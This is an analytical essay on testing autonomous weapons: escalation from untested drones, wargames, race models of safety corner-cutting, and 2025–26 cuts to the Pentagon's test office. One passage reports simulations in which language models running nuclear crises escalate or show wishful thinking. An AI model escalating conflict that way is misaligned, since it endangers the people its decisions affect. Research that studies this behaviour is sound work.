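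Ukraine could learn more about how carefully Russia tests its autonomous weapons by examining the computers it has captured. If they are as readable as Ukrainian officials say, an independent laboratory could run the recognition software on several thousand pictures of military trucks, buses, fuel tanks and ordinary streets, then publish the error rates. These would measure how well the software works, which is not quite the same as how carefully its makers tested it, but some faults would also indicate how it was tested. If the software mistook every snow-covered car for a military truck, then its makers either didn't test it in winter or found the fault and accepted it. Comparing versions captured months apart would show whether they corrected such faults.

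Investigators would need the makers' records, from a leak, a defector or a captured office, to tell whether the makers had failed to test or had ignored the results. China has fought no recent war that left wreckage to study, so outsiders would need PLA test standards, contracts for evaluation work, and accident reports. The most useful evidence would be a document in which a Chinese test officer rejected a weapon that commanders wanted, along with a record of what the commanders did next.

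## What an untested weapon does to the other side

An army that fields autonomous weapons without testing them endangers its enemy and civilians as well as its own troops. Most of what analysts know about these risks comes from wargames, analogies and reasoning, because no two armies have yet fought each other mainly with autonomous weapons.

### A malfunction that looks like an order

Suppose two neighboring states are close to war, but neither has fired. One of them sends its little-tested truck-hunting drones to patrol its side of the border. On a foggy night one drone drifts across, finds an army truck and destroys it, killing four soldiers. The soldiers' government sees that the drone did what it was built to do. The other government phones to say that the software failed, but it would say the same if it had ordered the attack.

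If there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the rival would order such an attack that night, the chance that somebody ordered this one depends on how often the drones malfunction in this way.

| Chance of such a malfunction that night | Chance that somebody ordered the attack |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |

If everyone knew that the drones were unreliable, the excuse would be fairly easy to believe. But without tests, even their owner can't tell which row applies. A reputation for faulty drones would also help a government that wanted to attack and then deny it.

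*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes a false alarm on September 26, 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve more than five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. Soviet satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as launches. The Soviets could have called Washington on the hotline, but they could not have learned from an American denial whether the attack was real.

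Petrov could reason this way because the false attack was so small. A software fault might produce a much larger false attack, because every drone with the same software would have the same fault. If a bad update sent fifty drones across the border in the same hour, the accident would look like a planned offensive.

Scharre is especially wary of armed autonomous drones on patrol before a war. A commander who launches a single-use weapon such as the Harpy has already decided to attack something, but a commander who sends a reusable drone on patrol may be letting its software determine whether a war starts.

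His paper argues from engineering and past accidents, and it compares autonomous weapons with semi-autonomous ones, not tested weapons with untested ones. The distinction matters because testing makes a fault less likely, while a person who approves each attack can stop a fault from spreading.

### Erratic behavior spreads

Suppose the careful army guards a river crossing with a gun that shoots down drones automatically. In its trials, attack drones flew fast and straight at the crossing, while farmers' and medics' drones flew slowly and kept their distance, and the gun almost always distinguished between them. The enemy then sends drones that nobody has tested under jamming. They lose their way, slow down, circle over a village and drift back toward the river, so the gun classifies them as harmless. The army can leave the gun as it is and risk losing the crossing when one of the strays finally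 attacks, or it can set the gun to fire at slow drones too, which means shooting down the medics' drones.

The enemy's behavior was one of the conditions in the gun's operating envelope, and it has changed, even though the gun and the weather have not. The careful army now has to retest the gun against wandering drones, restrict its use or put a person in charge of each shot. With any of these, the army loses some of the advantage it gained by testing.

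The problem is less serious if the gun has already been tested against a good opposing team, since an enemy who looks for weaknesses is usually more dangerous than one whose drones are lost. But an opposing team imitates an enemy with a purpose, so it may never think to have a drone circle a village, as a lost one might.

A faulty weapon can cause trouble without attacking anything. If a drone no longer obeys commands, both armies may have to keep out of its area, much as they would avoid a minefield. Scharre credits this comparison to John Borrie, a UN disarmament researcher.

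Experts in a wargame concluded that the United States should adopt safety rules for its uncrewed boats, submarines and aircraft even if China rejected or broke them, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024). The Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution ran the game, which was set during a future crisis in the South China Sea where both countries had deployed large fleets of these machines. Tom Shugart, who convened the game, argued that the United States would give up little by following the rules because it would probably program its machines that way in any case. The article compares this to careful driving, which lowers your risk of a crash even though a reckless driver may still hit you.

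Suppose a careless side's boats cause an accident in 10 percent of encounters, and a careful side's boats in 1 percent. If both sides are careless, 19 percent of encounters involve an accident. If one side becomes careful, the figure falls to 11 percent, and if both do, it falls to 2 percent. One side's care is worthwhile, but it can't bring the risk below the 10 percent that the other side causes. The wargame didn't measure accident rates, so its conclusion rests on the players' judgment.

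### Machines that answer machines

Suppose two squadrons of drone boats are shadowing each other in a disputed strait. The careful side has programmed its boats to return one burst of fire for each burst they receive, and the rule has passed every test. The careless side's boats return two bursts for each one, because nobody tested that rule against an opponent that also fires back automatically. One of the careless boats misclassifies sunlight on a wave as a muzzle flash and fires two bursts. The careful boats return two, the careless boats answer with four, and the numbers keep doubling. If each doubling takes four seconds, the careless boats are firing 64 bursts at a time after 20 seconds, when an officer on shore may only just have noticed the alarm.

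If one side answers each burst with *a* bursts and the other with *b*, the exchange grows when *a* × *b* is more than 1 and dies out when it is less than 1. Here *b* is 2, so the careful side could stop the spiral by itself if its boats answered fewer than half of the bursts. But they would then be poorly defended against a real attack. The careful side would also need to know *b*, which even the enemy may not know.

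The best-documented spiral of this kind happened on the stock market. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost nearly 10 percent of its value within minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the American regulators' account of how it unfolded in a market for stock index futures, which are contracts that track share prices:

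1. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company's program began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. Fast trading programs bought many of the contracts and were soon passing them back and forth. In one period of 14 seconds they traded 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.
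3. This trading raised the volume, which led the fund company's program to sell faster.
4. By 2:45:28 p.m. the buy orders waiting in the market had fallen to less than 1 percent of their level that morning. An automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds.
5. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 p.m. they had almost returned to their earlier level.

Kirilenko and colleagues compared the crash with the three days before it and found that the fast traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. Testing one of their programs under ordinary conditions would therefore probably have found nothing wrong. The careful side's boats could likewise pass every test on their own and still join a spiral that a careless opponent started. But the cause of the crash remains disputed. Scharre notes that American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market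 in 2015, and that independent researchers suspect a combination of causes.

The analogy with markets fails in several ways, some of which make war look worse. An exchange can stop trading for five seconds, but as Scharre points out, nobody can call a time-out in a war. Exchanges can also cancel mistaken trades afterward. Low prices eventually attract buyers, which helps a market recover, whereas a navy that has lost a boat has a reason to send more.

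Physical limits make a runaway exchange of fire less likely to last. A trading program can buy and sell thousands of times a minute, but a boat has to aim, its missiles take time to arrive, and it eventually runs out of ammunition. The risk of escalation within seconds is greatest where weapons are already close together, or in cyber and electronic attacks, which don't have to travel far or use ammunition.

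Speed may also be dangerous before any machine fires. In *When Speed Kills* (2019), the political scientist Michael Horowitz asks how faster operations and less human control would affect arms races, deterrence and escalation. He draws on security studies and military history, according to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, so his conclusions are not experimental results. NTI's *Risky Business* reports his point that fighting at machine speed can bring faster victory but also faster defeat. A leader who expects to lose within hours has a reason to strike first, or to hand decisions to machines in advance.

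In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which is mainly about nuclear weapons, Horowitz also gives reasons to doubt the more alarming predictions. He argues that armies want their systems to work and test them strictly, and that leaders want to keep control of escalation. This is a good argument about armies that test their weapons, but it is less reassuring about one that doesn't.

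### Weapons that are easy to mislead

An army that doesn't test its drones properly can also help its enemy. Suppose its drones attack warm, box-shaped objects near roads, and nobody has tested them against decoys. At first, 40 of every 100 drones hit the defenders' trucks and 10 hit civilian vehicles. The defenders work out the weakness from wreckage and put out plywood boxes with small heaters inside. Seventy of the next 100 drones attack the boxes. If the other 30 behave as before, 12 hit the defenders' trucks and 3 hit civilian vehicles.

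Whether the decoy boxes make civilians safer depends on where the defenders put them. Boxes in an empty quarry protect bus passengers as well as soldiers. Boxes beside a village save just as many trucks, but 70 drones explode near people's homes. The law of war allows decoys but forbids using civilians as a shield.

Scharre distinguishes "spoofing", which misleads a weapon with false data, from "behavioral hacking", which exploits the weapon's predictable behavior. If drones always attacked the last vehicle in a line, for example, a ruthless commander could have his convoy drive just ahead of a bus so that they hit the bus instead. Scharre also expects enemies to try to turn autonomous weapons against their owner's troops. Soldiers would probably ignore a radio order to attack their own side, but software might follow it.

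A person can sometimes divert a weapon from the wrong target at the last moment. In 1999 the crew of an American jet was steering a missile toward the reported position of a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact the picture cleared, and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left they steered the missile into an empty field. An autonomous weapon could do the same only if its makers had trained it to recognize churches and tested whether it did.

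An enemy can exploit any behavior it can predict, and well-tested weapons tend to behave predictably, so testing doesn't remove the risk of manipulation. But testers can at least find the easiest tricks before the enemy does.

The same danger extends to the systems that warn of an attack. *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance* (Ariga, 2026) describes how a warning of a missile launch over the Korean Peninsula would probably pass through several automated stages before it reached a person. Each stage speeds up the warning but also gives an attacker something else to interfere with.

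### What wargames have found

The main wargame on autonomous systems and escalation appears in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND. In its scenario China has become the dominant power in East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it, and everyone has autonomous systems. An account published by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organization, describes the main moves:

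1. Japan and the United States held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands, with their ships' missile defenses set to work fully automatically. China only watched.
2. China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side could see no point in this, and the blockade failed.
3. China then used submarines and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and an uncrewed cargo ship sank. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.
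4. Japan and the United States sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
5. China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets, which suffered damage and casualties and withdrew.

Wong says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the machines "escalated in ways that humans didn't expect and couldn't manage". RAND's summary attributes some of the escalation to the speed of the autonomous systems. But misunderstanding is easier to see than speed in the published moves. The lone destroyer baffled the Americans, and the decision to sink the submarine seems to have come from people who had run out of patience.

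The game is therefore better evidence that a machine's actions can be hard to interpret than that machines will start a war within seconds. It was also a single game, and the foundation cautions that different players might have acted differently. It did not compare tested machines with untested ones. Nothing in the account suggests that China's AI malfunctioned, and a faulty one might have been even harder to understand.

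RAND concluded from a wargame that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire. In the game, Japan and the United States mostly took the safer approach, but they lost the initiative to China. A careful side may therefore have to accept a military disadvantage to keep a crisis under control.

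Newer experiments mostly study language models in the role of national leaders instead of weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compares 107 national security experts with simulated players in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) puts models from three companies in charge of simulated nuclear crises and finds that one managed escalation carefully while another was prone to wishful thinking. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) uses AI players in a crisis between two nuclear-armed states and argues that nobody yet knows why such models escalate.

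These studies matter if armies let language models advise commanders or choose targets. They have little bearing on the truck-hunting drone, whose image recognizer has no strategy and may start a crisis simply because it can't detect where the border is.

### Losing a machine or losing a crew

Some researchers expect machines to make crises calmer, because a government that has lost a drone has no deaths to avenge. The strongest evidence for this is an experiment that the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg reports in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). National security professionals responded to a crisis in which an American aircraft had been shot down. Teams were told at random that the aircraft was a drone or that it had a crew, and the scenarios were otherwise identical. According to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, every team that lost a crewed aircraft proposed retaliatory strikes,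 while none of the teams that lost a drone did.

Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than a single wargame like RAND's. A survey experiment supported the result, and at least one real crisis fits it. On June 20, 2019, at a time of high tension, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large and expensive reconnaissance drone. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) credits the absence of a crew with keeping the incident from becoming a wider war. President Trump said he had called off a strike on Iran because killing people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone.

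Lin-Greenberg also cautions that governments may start more confrontations if they are not risking their own people. Suppose an incident with a drone is one-fifth as likely to escalate as one with a crewed aircraft, but governments get into ten times as many incidents. The number of escalations would then double. The Forge's *Autonomous and automated weapon systems and traditional dynamics conflict escalation* likewise notes that his finding leaves open whether automation encourages leaders to take risks.

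A more basic problem is that his players were reacting to the loss of a machine, whereas an untested weapon may kill people by mistake. The drone that crossed the border destroyed a truck with four soldiers in it, and the teams in his experiment wanted to retaliate when the aircraft had Americans aboard. His results give good reason to expect that collisions between empty boats will stay small, but they also suggest that a drone that targets crewed trucks could be very provocative. Even when only machines are lost at first, people may die later. In the RAND game, Japan and the United States tolerated the sinking of an uncrewed ship, then sank a crewed submarine after they lost their aircraft too.

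### Who bears the harm

The harm from an untested weapon depends heavily on where its owner uses it. For the truck-hunting drone, the likely pattern is roughly this:

| Where the drone hunts | Whom it is most likely to hit by mistake | How soon its owner is likely to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Near its own front line | Its own side's troops | Within hours |
| On a tense border before a war | The other side's troops or border guards | At once, from the other government |
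| Behind enemy lines, near towns | Civilians | Late or never |

Scharre worries most about "mass fratricide", in which a weapon kills large numbers of its own side's troops. The careless side suffers the harm from its own haste, so it has a strong reason to fix the fault. Fixing it also protects civilians if the same fault endangered them.

If an untested weapon attacks by mistake on a tense border, soldiers on the other side die first. Their government then has to decide within hours whether to believe an excuse it can't check. If it retaliates, people on both sides suffer for the mistake, including those whose own government tested its weapons carefully.

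Civilians behind enemy lines have the least protection, and longer flights put them at greater risk. Scharre compares HARM, an American anti-radar missile that flies for about four and a half minutes, with the Harpy, which can search for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same flaw, the Harpy would have over 30 times as long to find a wrong target, and could find one much farther from the people who launched it. A fault that mostly kills people in enemy-held towns could remain through many software updates, because the soldiers who report faults to the maker would never see it.

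## Whether military competition weakens testing

A careless army also does harm if its haste leads a rival to cut its own tests. Scharre and the supporters of a treaty both fear this. Most mathematical models of when competitors cut corners describe a race for one decisive technology, so they need some changes before they fit weapons like the truck-hunting drone. There is less evidence about real armies, and the best of it comes from the United States.

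### A race that rewards carelessness

The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. They had in mind teams racing to build the first powerful AI, but they write that it can apply to other races with a large advantage for whoever finishes first. It works as follows:

- Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
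- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds. The number *e* stands for enmity. When it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

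Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows how capable anyone is, including itself. They all face the same choice, so they all pick the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now one team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε:

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
2. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ.
3. If it was going to win anyway, which happens with probability 1/*n*, its project is now more likely to end in disaster by ε. This costs it ε/*n*.

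Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives *se*/μ = 1/*n*, or:

*s* = μ/(*en*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams that are bitter enemies (*n* = 2, *e* = 1) and μ = 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time.

Both teams would prefer to be careful. If both chose complete safety, a level of 1, each would win half the time and have an expected payoff of 0.5. But a team that lowered its safety to 0.8 while its rival stayed at 1 would win 68 percent of the time, for an expected payoff of 0.8 × 0.68, or about 0.54. The rival would then cut its own safety. The cuts stop when both teams reach a safety level of 0.5, where each has an expected payoff of only 0.25 and neither can do better by changing its level alone.

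Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of their formulas for four races.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bitter enemies (*e* = 1, μ = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two milder rivals (*e* = 0.5, μ = 1) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
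| Two bitter enemies, capability matters more (*e* = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five bitter enemies (*e* = 1, μ = 1) | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The chance of disaster rises with enmity and, in these examples, with the number of rivals. It falls when capability matters more, because cutting precautions then gains a team less. It is higher when teams know about their capabilities than when they know nothing, since a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and two teams that know they are level can each pull ahead by taking slightly less care.

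The zeros reflect a limit of the model, which lets a team choose complete safety even though no test campaign can bring a weapon's error rate to zero. The direction of each effect is therefore more believable than the percentages.

### What rivals know about each other

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead makes the chance of winning depend on the size of the lead. In a race between two states, the one with a lead of *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where a higher *m* makes a given lead more decisive. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 65 percent if *m* is 6, and 99 percent if *m* is 50.

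More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly raises a state's chance of winning. If the outcome depends mostly on luck, a state has little reason to take the risk.

Information about a rival's capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. States that discover their capabilities are far apart compete less, since the leader can be careful without losing its lead and the laggard has little hope of catching up, but states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. Which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness (*m*). In one example with high enmity, the race is more dangerous when both states' capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own if *m* is above about 6, and less dangerous if *m* is below that.

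This result supports openness more than the earlier model did. If a lead of a few months doesn't decide a war, governments should usually make the race safer by revealing how capable their weapons are. The model does not cover the effect of revealing how carefully they test.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four cases:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Each side knows only its own capability** | South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s, and no rival raced it. Low risk. | The United States wrongly believed that it was far behind in missiles, and built them quickly. High risk. |
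| **Both sides' capabilities are public** | The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and the United States hurried its own satellite program. High risk. | Most states without nuclear weapons accepted that they could not catch up and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Low risk. |

These cases fit the theory, but the researchers chose them to illustrate it, so they don't test it. They also provide more evidence of how fast states built than of how many safety checks they skipped. After Sputnik, for instance, an American satellite launch failed in December 1957 and another succeeded about two months later. Haste may have caused the failure, but early rockets often failed.

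The wartime atomic bomb project bears more directly on testing. Early estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results openly. As the estimates improved and a bomb began to look achievable, the work became secret and spending rose steeply. The physicist Edward Teller worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the government to delay for more calculations. His colleagues showed that this was very unlikely, but they were still uneasy when they tested the bomb in 1945. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. The project suggests that fear of a rival can lead careful people to accept a risk they would rather study for longer, although these scientists did calculate the risk first.

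Being behind can also affect how much risk a state takes. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, avoids a risky technology until it catches up. A highly hostile and capable laggard is more dangerous because it can still win if it cuts corners. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar effect. An idealized game is modest evidence about defense ministries, but it suggests that a government's belief that it is behind may weaken testing more than its belief that it is competing.

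An arms race in drones is probably not very decisive. In Ukraine, each side soon counters the advantage the other gains from a new drone or jammer, so the theory predicts less corner-cutting than in a race for a weapon that would settle the war. But governments act on their beliefs, and some believe AI will be decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world".

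### When an army pays for its own mistakes

The models above assume that a disaster would be equally bad for everyone. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which reuses the model by Armstrong and colleagues, points out this assumption. The assumption fits an engineered germ that escapes from a laboratory better than a drone that attacks the wrong truck.

Rivals may rush even when a disaster would harm them all. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. In the model, players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. If a rival may cause the same catastrophe anyway, holding back gives a player little protection and may mean losing the prize.

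*To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that players who ignore safety save money and move faster but bear the risk alone. An untested weapon fits this assumption only partly, since an untested drone can kill its owner's troops as well as people on the other side.

Suppose an army can field the truck-hunting drone three months early by skipping most of its tests. If the rival is still testing, the head start saves 60 of the army's soldiers and kills 60 more of the rival's. The army's untested drones also kill 30 people on the rival's side by mistake, along with some of the army's own troops. If both armies skip the tests, neither gets a head start. The table shows the result for one army, in lives, compared with both sides testing fully.

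| This army's choice | Rival tests fully | Rival skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tests fully | 0 | −90 |
| Skips tests, and its drones kill 20 of its own troops | +40 | −50 |
| Skips tests, and its drones kill 90 of its own troops | −30 | −120 |

An army gains from skipping tests only if the head start saves more of its own people than its faulty weapons kill. Suppose the head start saves 60 lives. If the untested drones kill 20 of the army's own troops, skipping the tests leaves it 40 lives better off than testing, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both skip the tests, and each ends up 50 lives worse off than if both had tested. If the drones kill 90, skipping the tests leaves the army 30 lives worse off, whatever the rival does, so an army that cares only about its own side will test even if its enemy doesn't.

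The 30 people killed on the other side don't affect this choice. Even if the number were 300, an army that would lose 20 of its own people by skipping the tests would still skip them, and each side would end up 320 lives worse off. Competition therefore puts the most pressure on tests for mistakes that hurt other people, such as attacks on buses in an enemy town.

Several real features of weapons change the sum:

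- **A head start with a bad weapon is worth less.** If untested drones destroy half as many trucks, the lead may save only 30 soldiers, and skipping the tests stops paying at half the own losses.
- **The army doesn't know its own losses in advance.** If it thinks 20 and 90 are equally likely, it expects 55, which is just below 60, so it skips the tests. A short trial that revealed the true figure would save an average of 15 lives, minus the cost of the delay. If every week of the head start is worth the same, a trial of up to about six weeks would still be worthwhile.
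- **The people who decide may not bear the losses.** An official whose career depends on a delivery date has a reason to hurry even if the army as a whole does not.
- **In peacetime the lead may never matter.** It saves lives only if a war starts before the rival catches up, whereas an army that buys thousands of faulty drones loses the money in any case.

Mistakes by both sides can also create a shared danger, such as a war that neither side ordered. Emery-Xu and colleagues extended their model to cases where the loser's care also affects the risk, and found that both states then take less care, because each state's precautions partly protect its rival and it can't control the risk that the rival creates. When neither state knows its capability, enmity is at its maximum and both sides' care counts equally, safety can fall to half of what it would be if only the winner's care counted. This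 version suits autonomous weapons better than the original, because an army that comes second in a drone race still uses its drones.

Better safety technology can help less than hoped. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that when rivals are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer can encourage rivals to deploy them. For example, an army might hold back a drone that often flies out of its permitted area, then field it once a reliable monitor keeps it inside, even though nobody has tested the software that recognizes and chooses its targets.

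### Cuts to the American test office

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*, an audit published on June 30, 2026, gives the number of authorized civilian posts before and after the cuts.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
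| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

The office lost two-thirds of its posts within weeks and had recovered to about half its former size by January. The cyber team regained nearly all its posts, but the land warfare team, which would probably oversee a drone that hunts trucks, still had only 5 of 19.

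Hegseth also ended the office's contractor support, which *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2025) puts at between 100 and 200 people. Many worked for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that also manages the Pentagon's test data. GAO reports that the stoppage disrupted the office's access to that data for about two months.

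The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO found that several factors, not just the lack of staff, led the office to shorten the list. The shorter list also reduced the effect of the staff cuts. The office had about three programs for each civilian post before the cuts, nearly six at the low point in June 2025 and just under four in January 2026.

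This ratio does not reflect a loss of expertise. The officers who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had received more programs, programs in fields they did not know, or both. They thought this made it more likely that troops would get weapons with undocumented shortcomings. GAO concluded that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. The evidence for the greater risk is the officers' judgment, and GAO did not identify a particular weapon that reached troops with a fault because of the cuts.

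Fast programs are the most likely to escape oversight. The Pentagon can buy weapons through a route called the middle tier of acquisition, which skips some of the usual steps. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the test office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programs, but that only 15 of roughly 110 were on its oversight list by February 2026. The office's officers worried that the armed services could use the route to avoid some tests. That would be especially easy with a new type of drone, which a service can present as a quick prototype.

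The cuts reduced oversight of testing rather than testing itself. The Army, Navy and Air Force have their own test organizations, which run most of the trials, and Directive 3000.09 still requires trials for autonomous weapons. A service can test a drone thoroughly without outside oversight, but because it also wants the drone, it may be slow to look for reasons not to buy it.

### Official reasons and critics

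In his order, Hegseth described some of the office's work as "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory". He wrote that an internal review had found that the office slowed the fielding of the best weapons. He expected the cuts to save about $300 million a year. The Pentagon added that it was returning the office to the role Congress had intended and placing more trust in the armed services.

Greg Zacharias, the office's former chief scientist, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the remaining staff would "unquestionably fail at their mission". William LaPlante, the Pentagon's head of acquisition under President Biden, said that the office kept the services and their contractors honest. He said a service's own testers might lack the influence to get a problem fixed, and he expected the need for test experts to grow as weapons use more AI.

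Frank Kendall, the former Air Force secretary who flew in the X-62A, was less critical. He valued the office's work on test plans and its reputation in Congress for honesty, but he called it "burdensome" and said that scaling it back might make some sense because its scope had grown over the years. His view deserves weight because he had run programs that the office examined and still wanted to keep its main functions. It supports trimming the office, but it hardly supports removing two-thirds of its posts in a month with a promise to consider requests for more money later.

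The office has also become less open. By the end of August 2026, it had taken all its public reports off its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to explain the removal. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026), a watchdog group in Washington, has archived the reports and the old oversight lists.

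Removing the reports may deny rivals some information about weak American weapons. It also makes it harder for the United States to show that it tests carefully, and Scharre and others hoped such evidence would reassure rivals. A Chinese planner who already suspects the Americans of cutting corners will probably become more suspicious when the reports disappear.

### Pressure from Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee pushed in the other direction with its draft of the 2027 defense bill. Besides the codified review process, the tests "against adaptive adversaries" and the incident database, the draft would require, according to the Arms Control Association, that:

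- operators can supervise a weapon, and stop it or take manual control;
- the weapon gives them enough data to monitor it;
- it keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

If the truck-hunting drone attacked a bus, the records might show testers whether it mistook the bus for a truck or lost track of a real truck nearby. But the records would have to survive the explosion or reach the operators before jamming cut the link.

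The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, so the committee was not trying to slow the weapons down. Two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced most of the language, and the Republican majority accepted it. Senators from both parties evidently thought the United States could compete and still test carefully.

The committee reported its bill on June 16, 2026, and the House passed its version on July 22. On December 8, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text drawing on both. The House released a version the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two sides had not settled everything.

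Section titles in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) suggest that some support for testing has survived. One section concerns the test office's deputy directors and the "availability of annual reports". Hegseth's reorganization had eliminated the senior deputy posts, so Congress may be trying to restore those posts and public access to the reports. Other sections cover a test and evaluation repository, regional test hubs, and autonomy requirements for uncrewed boats. No title in the research and testing part refers to the Senate committee's rules for autonomous weapons, but those rules could appear elsewhere in the bill.

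The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA*, a one-page summary of the bill, says the bill will accelerate autonomous systems and doesn't mention testing them. A summary this short leaves out most of a huge bill, but it suggests which goal the bill's sponsors thought would win votes.

The Senate draft would give new duties to a test office that has lost half its civilian posts, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding further. Unless Congress also pays for the staff to carry out these duties, the office may have to approve autonomous weapons based on the claims of the services that want them.

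### Was rivalry the cause?

Under the race models, the United States would have made the cuts because it saw China or Russia catching up and decided that speed mattered more than care. Some evidence fits this explanation. The Pentagon said that the reorganization would help "preserve our decisive advantage", which implies a competitor. Zacharias and another former official suspected that the cuts were meant to get new programs fielded very quickly, especially Golden Dome, a planned missile defense of the United States. Golden Dome is also a response to foreign weapons, though it has little to do with whether rivals test theirs.

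The timing of the cuts fits this explanation less well. Washington was already debating an AI arms race with China in 2021, when Scharre wrote about it, but the test office's oversight list grew from 237 programs that year to 265 in 2024, when the office also received the extra money to oversee fast programs. Rivalry was present throughout, so it can't by itself explain why oversight grew for three years and then shrank. The change of government in 2025 explains the timing better. President Trump's complaint in Memorandum 11 that competitors field AI with little oversight came a year after the cuts.

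Cost-cutting was clearly part of the reason for the cuts to the test office. *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* (Noury, 2026) reports that the Pentagon eliminated about 78,000 civilian posts in 2025, roughly 10 percent of the total. But a 10 percent cut would have removed about 9 of the test office's 89 posts, and the office lost 59. Hegseth must have had a reason for cutting this office so much more deeply than the rest of the department.

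Impatience with procurement is the most likely reason for Hegseth's order. The order gives it as a reason, and many people who disagree with him about testing are also impatient. In November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticized the "lagging pace" at which the Pentagon buys innovative technology. The next month GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* warned that the services' own reforms risked missing their goals.

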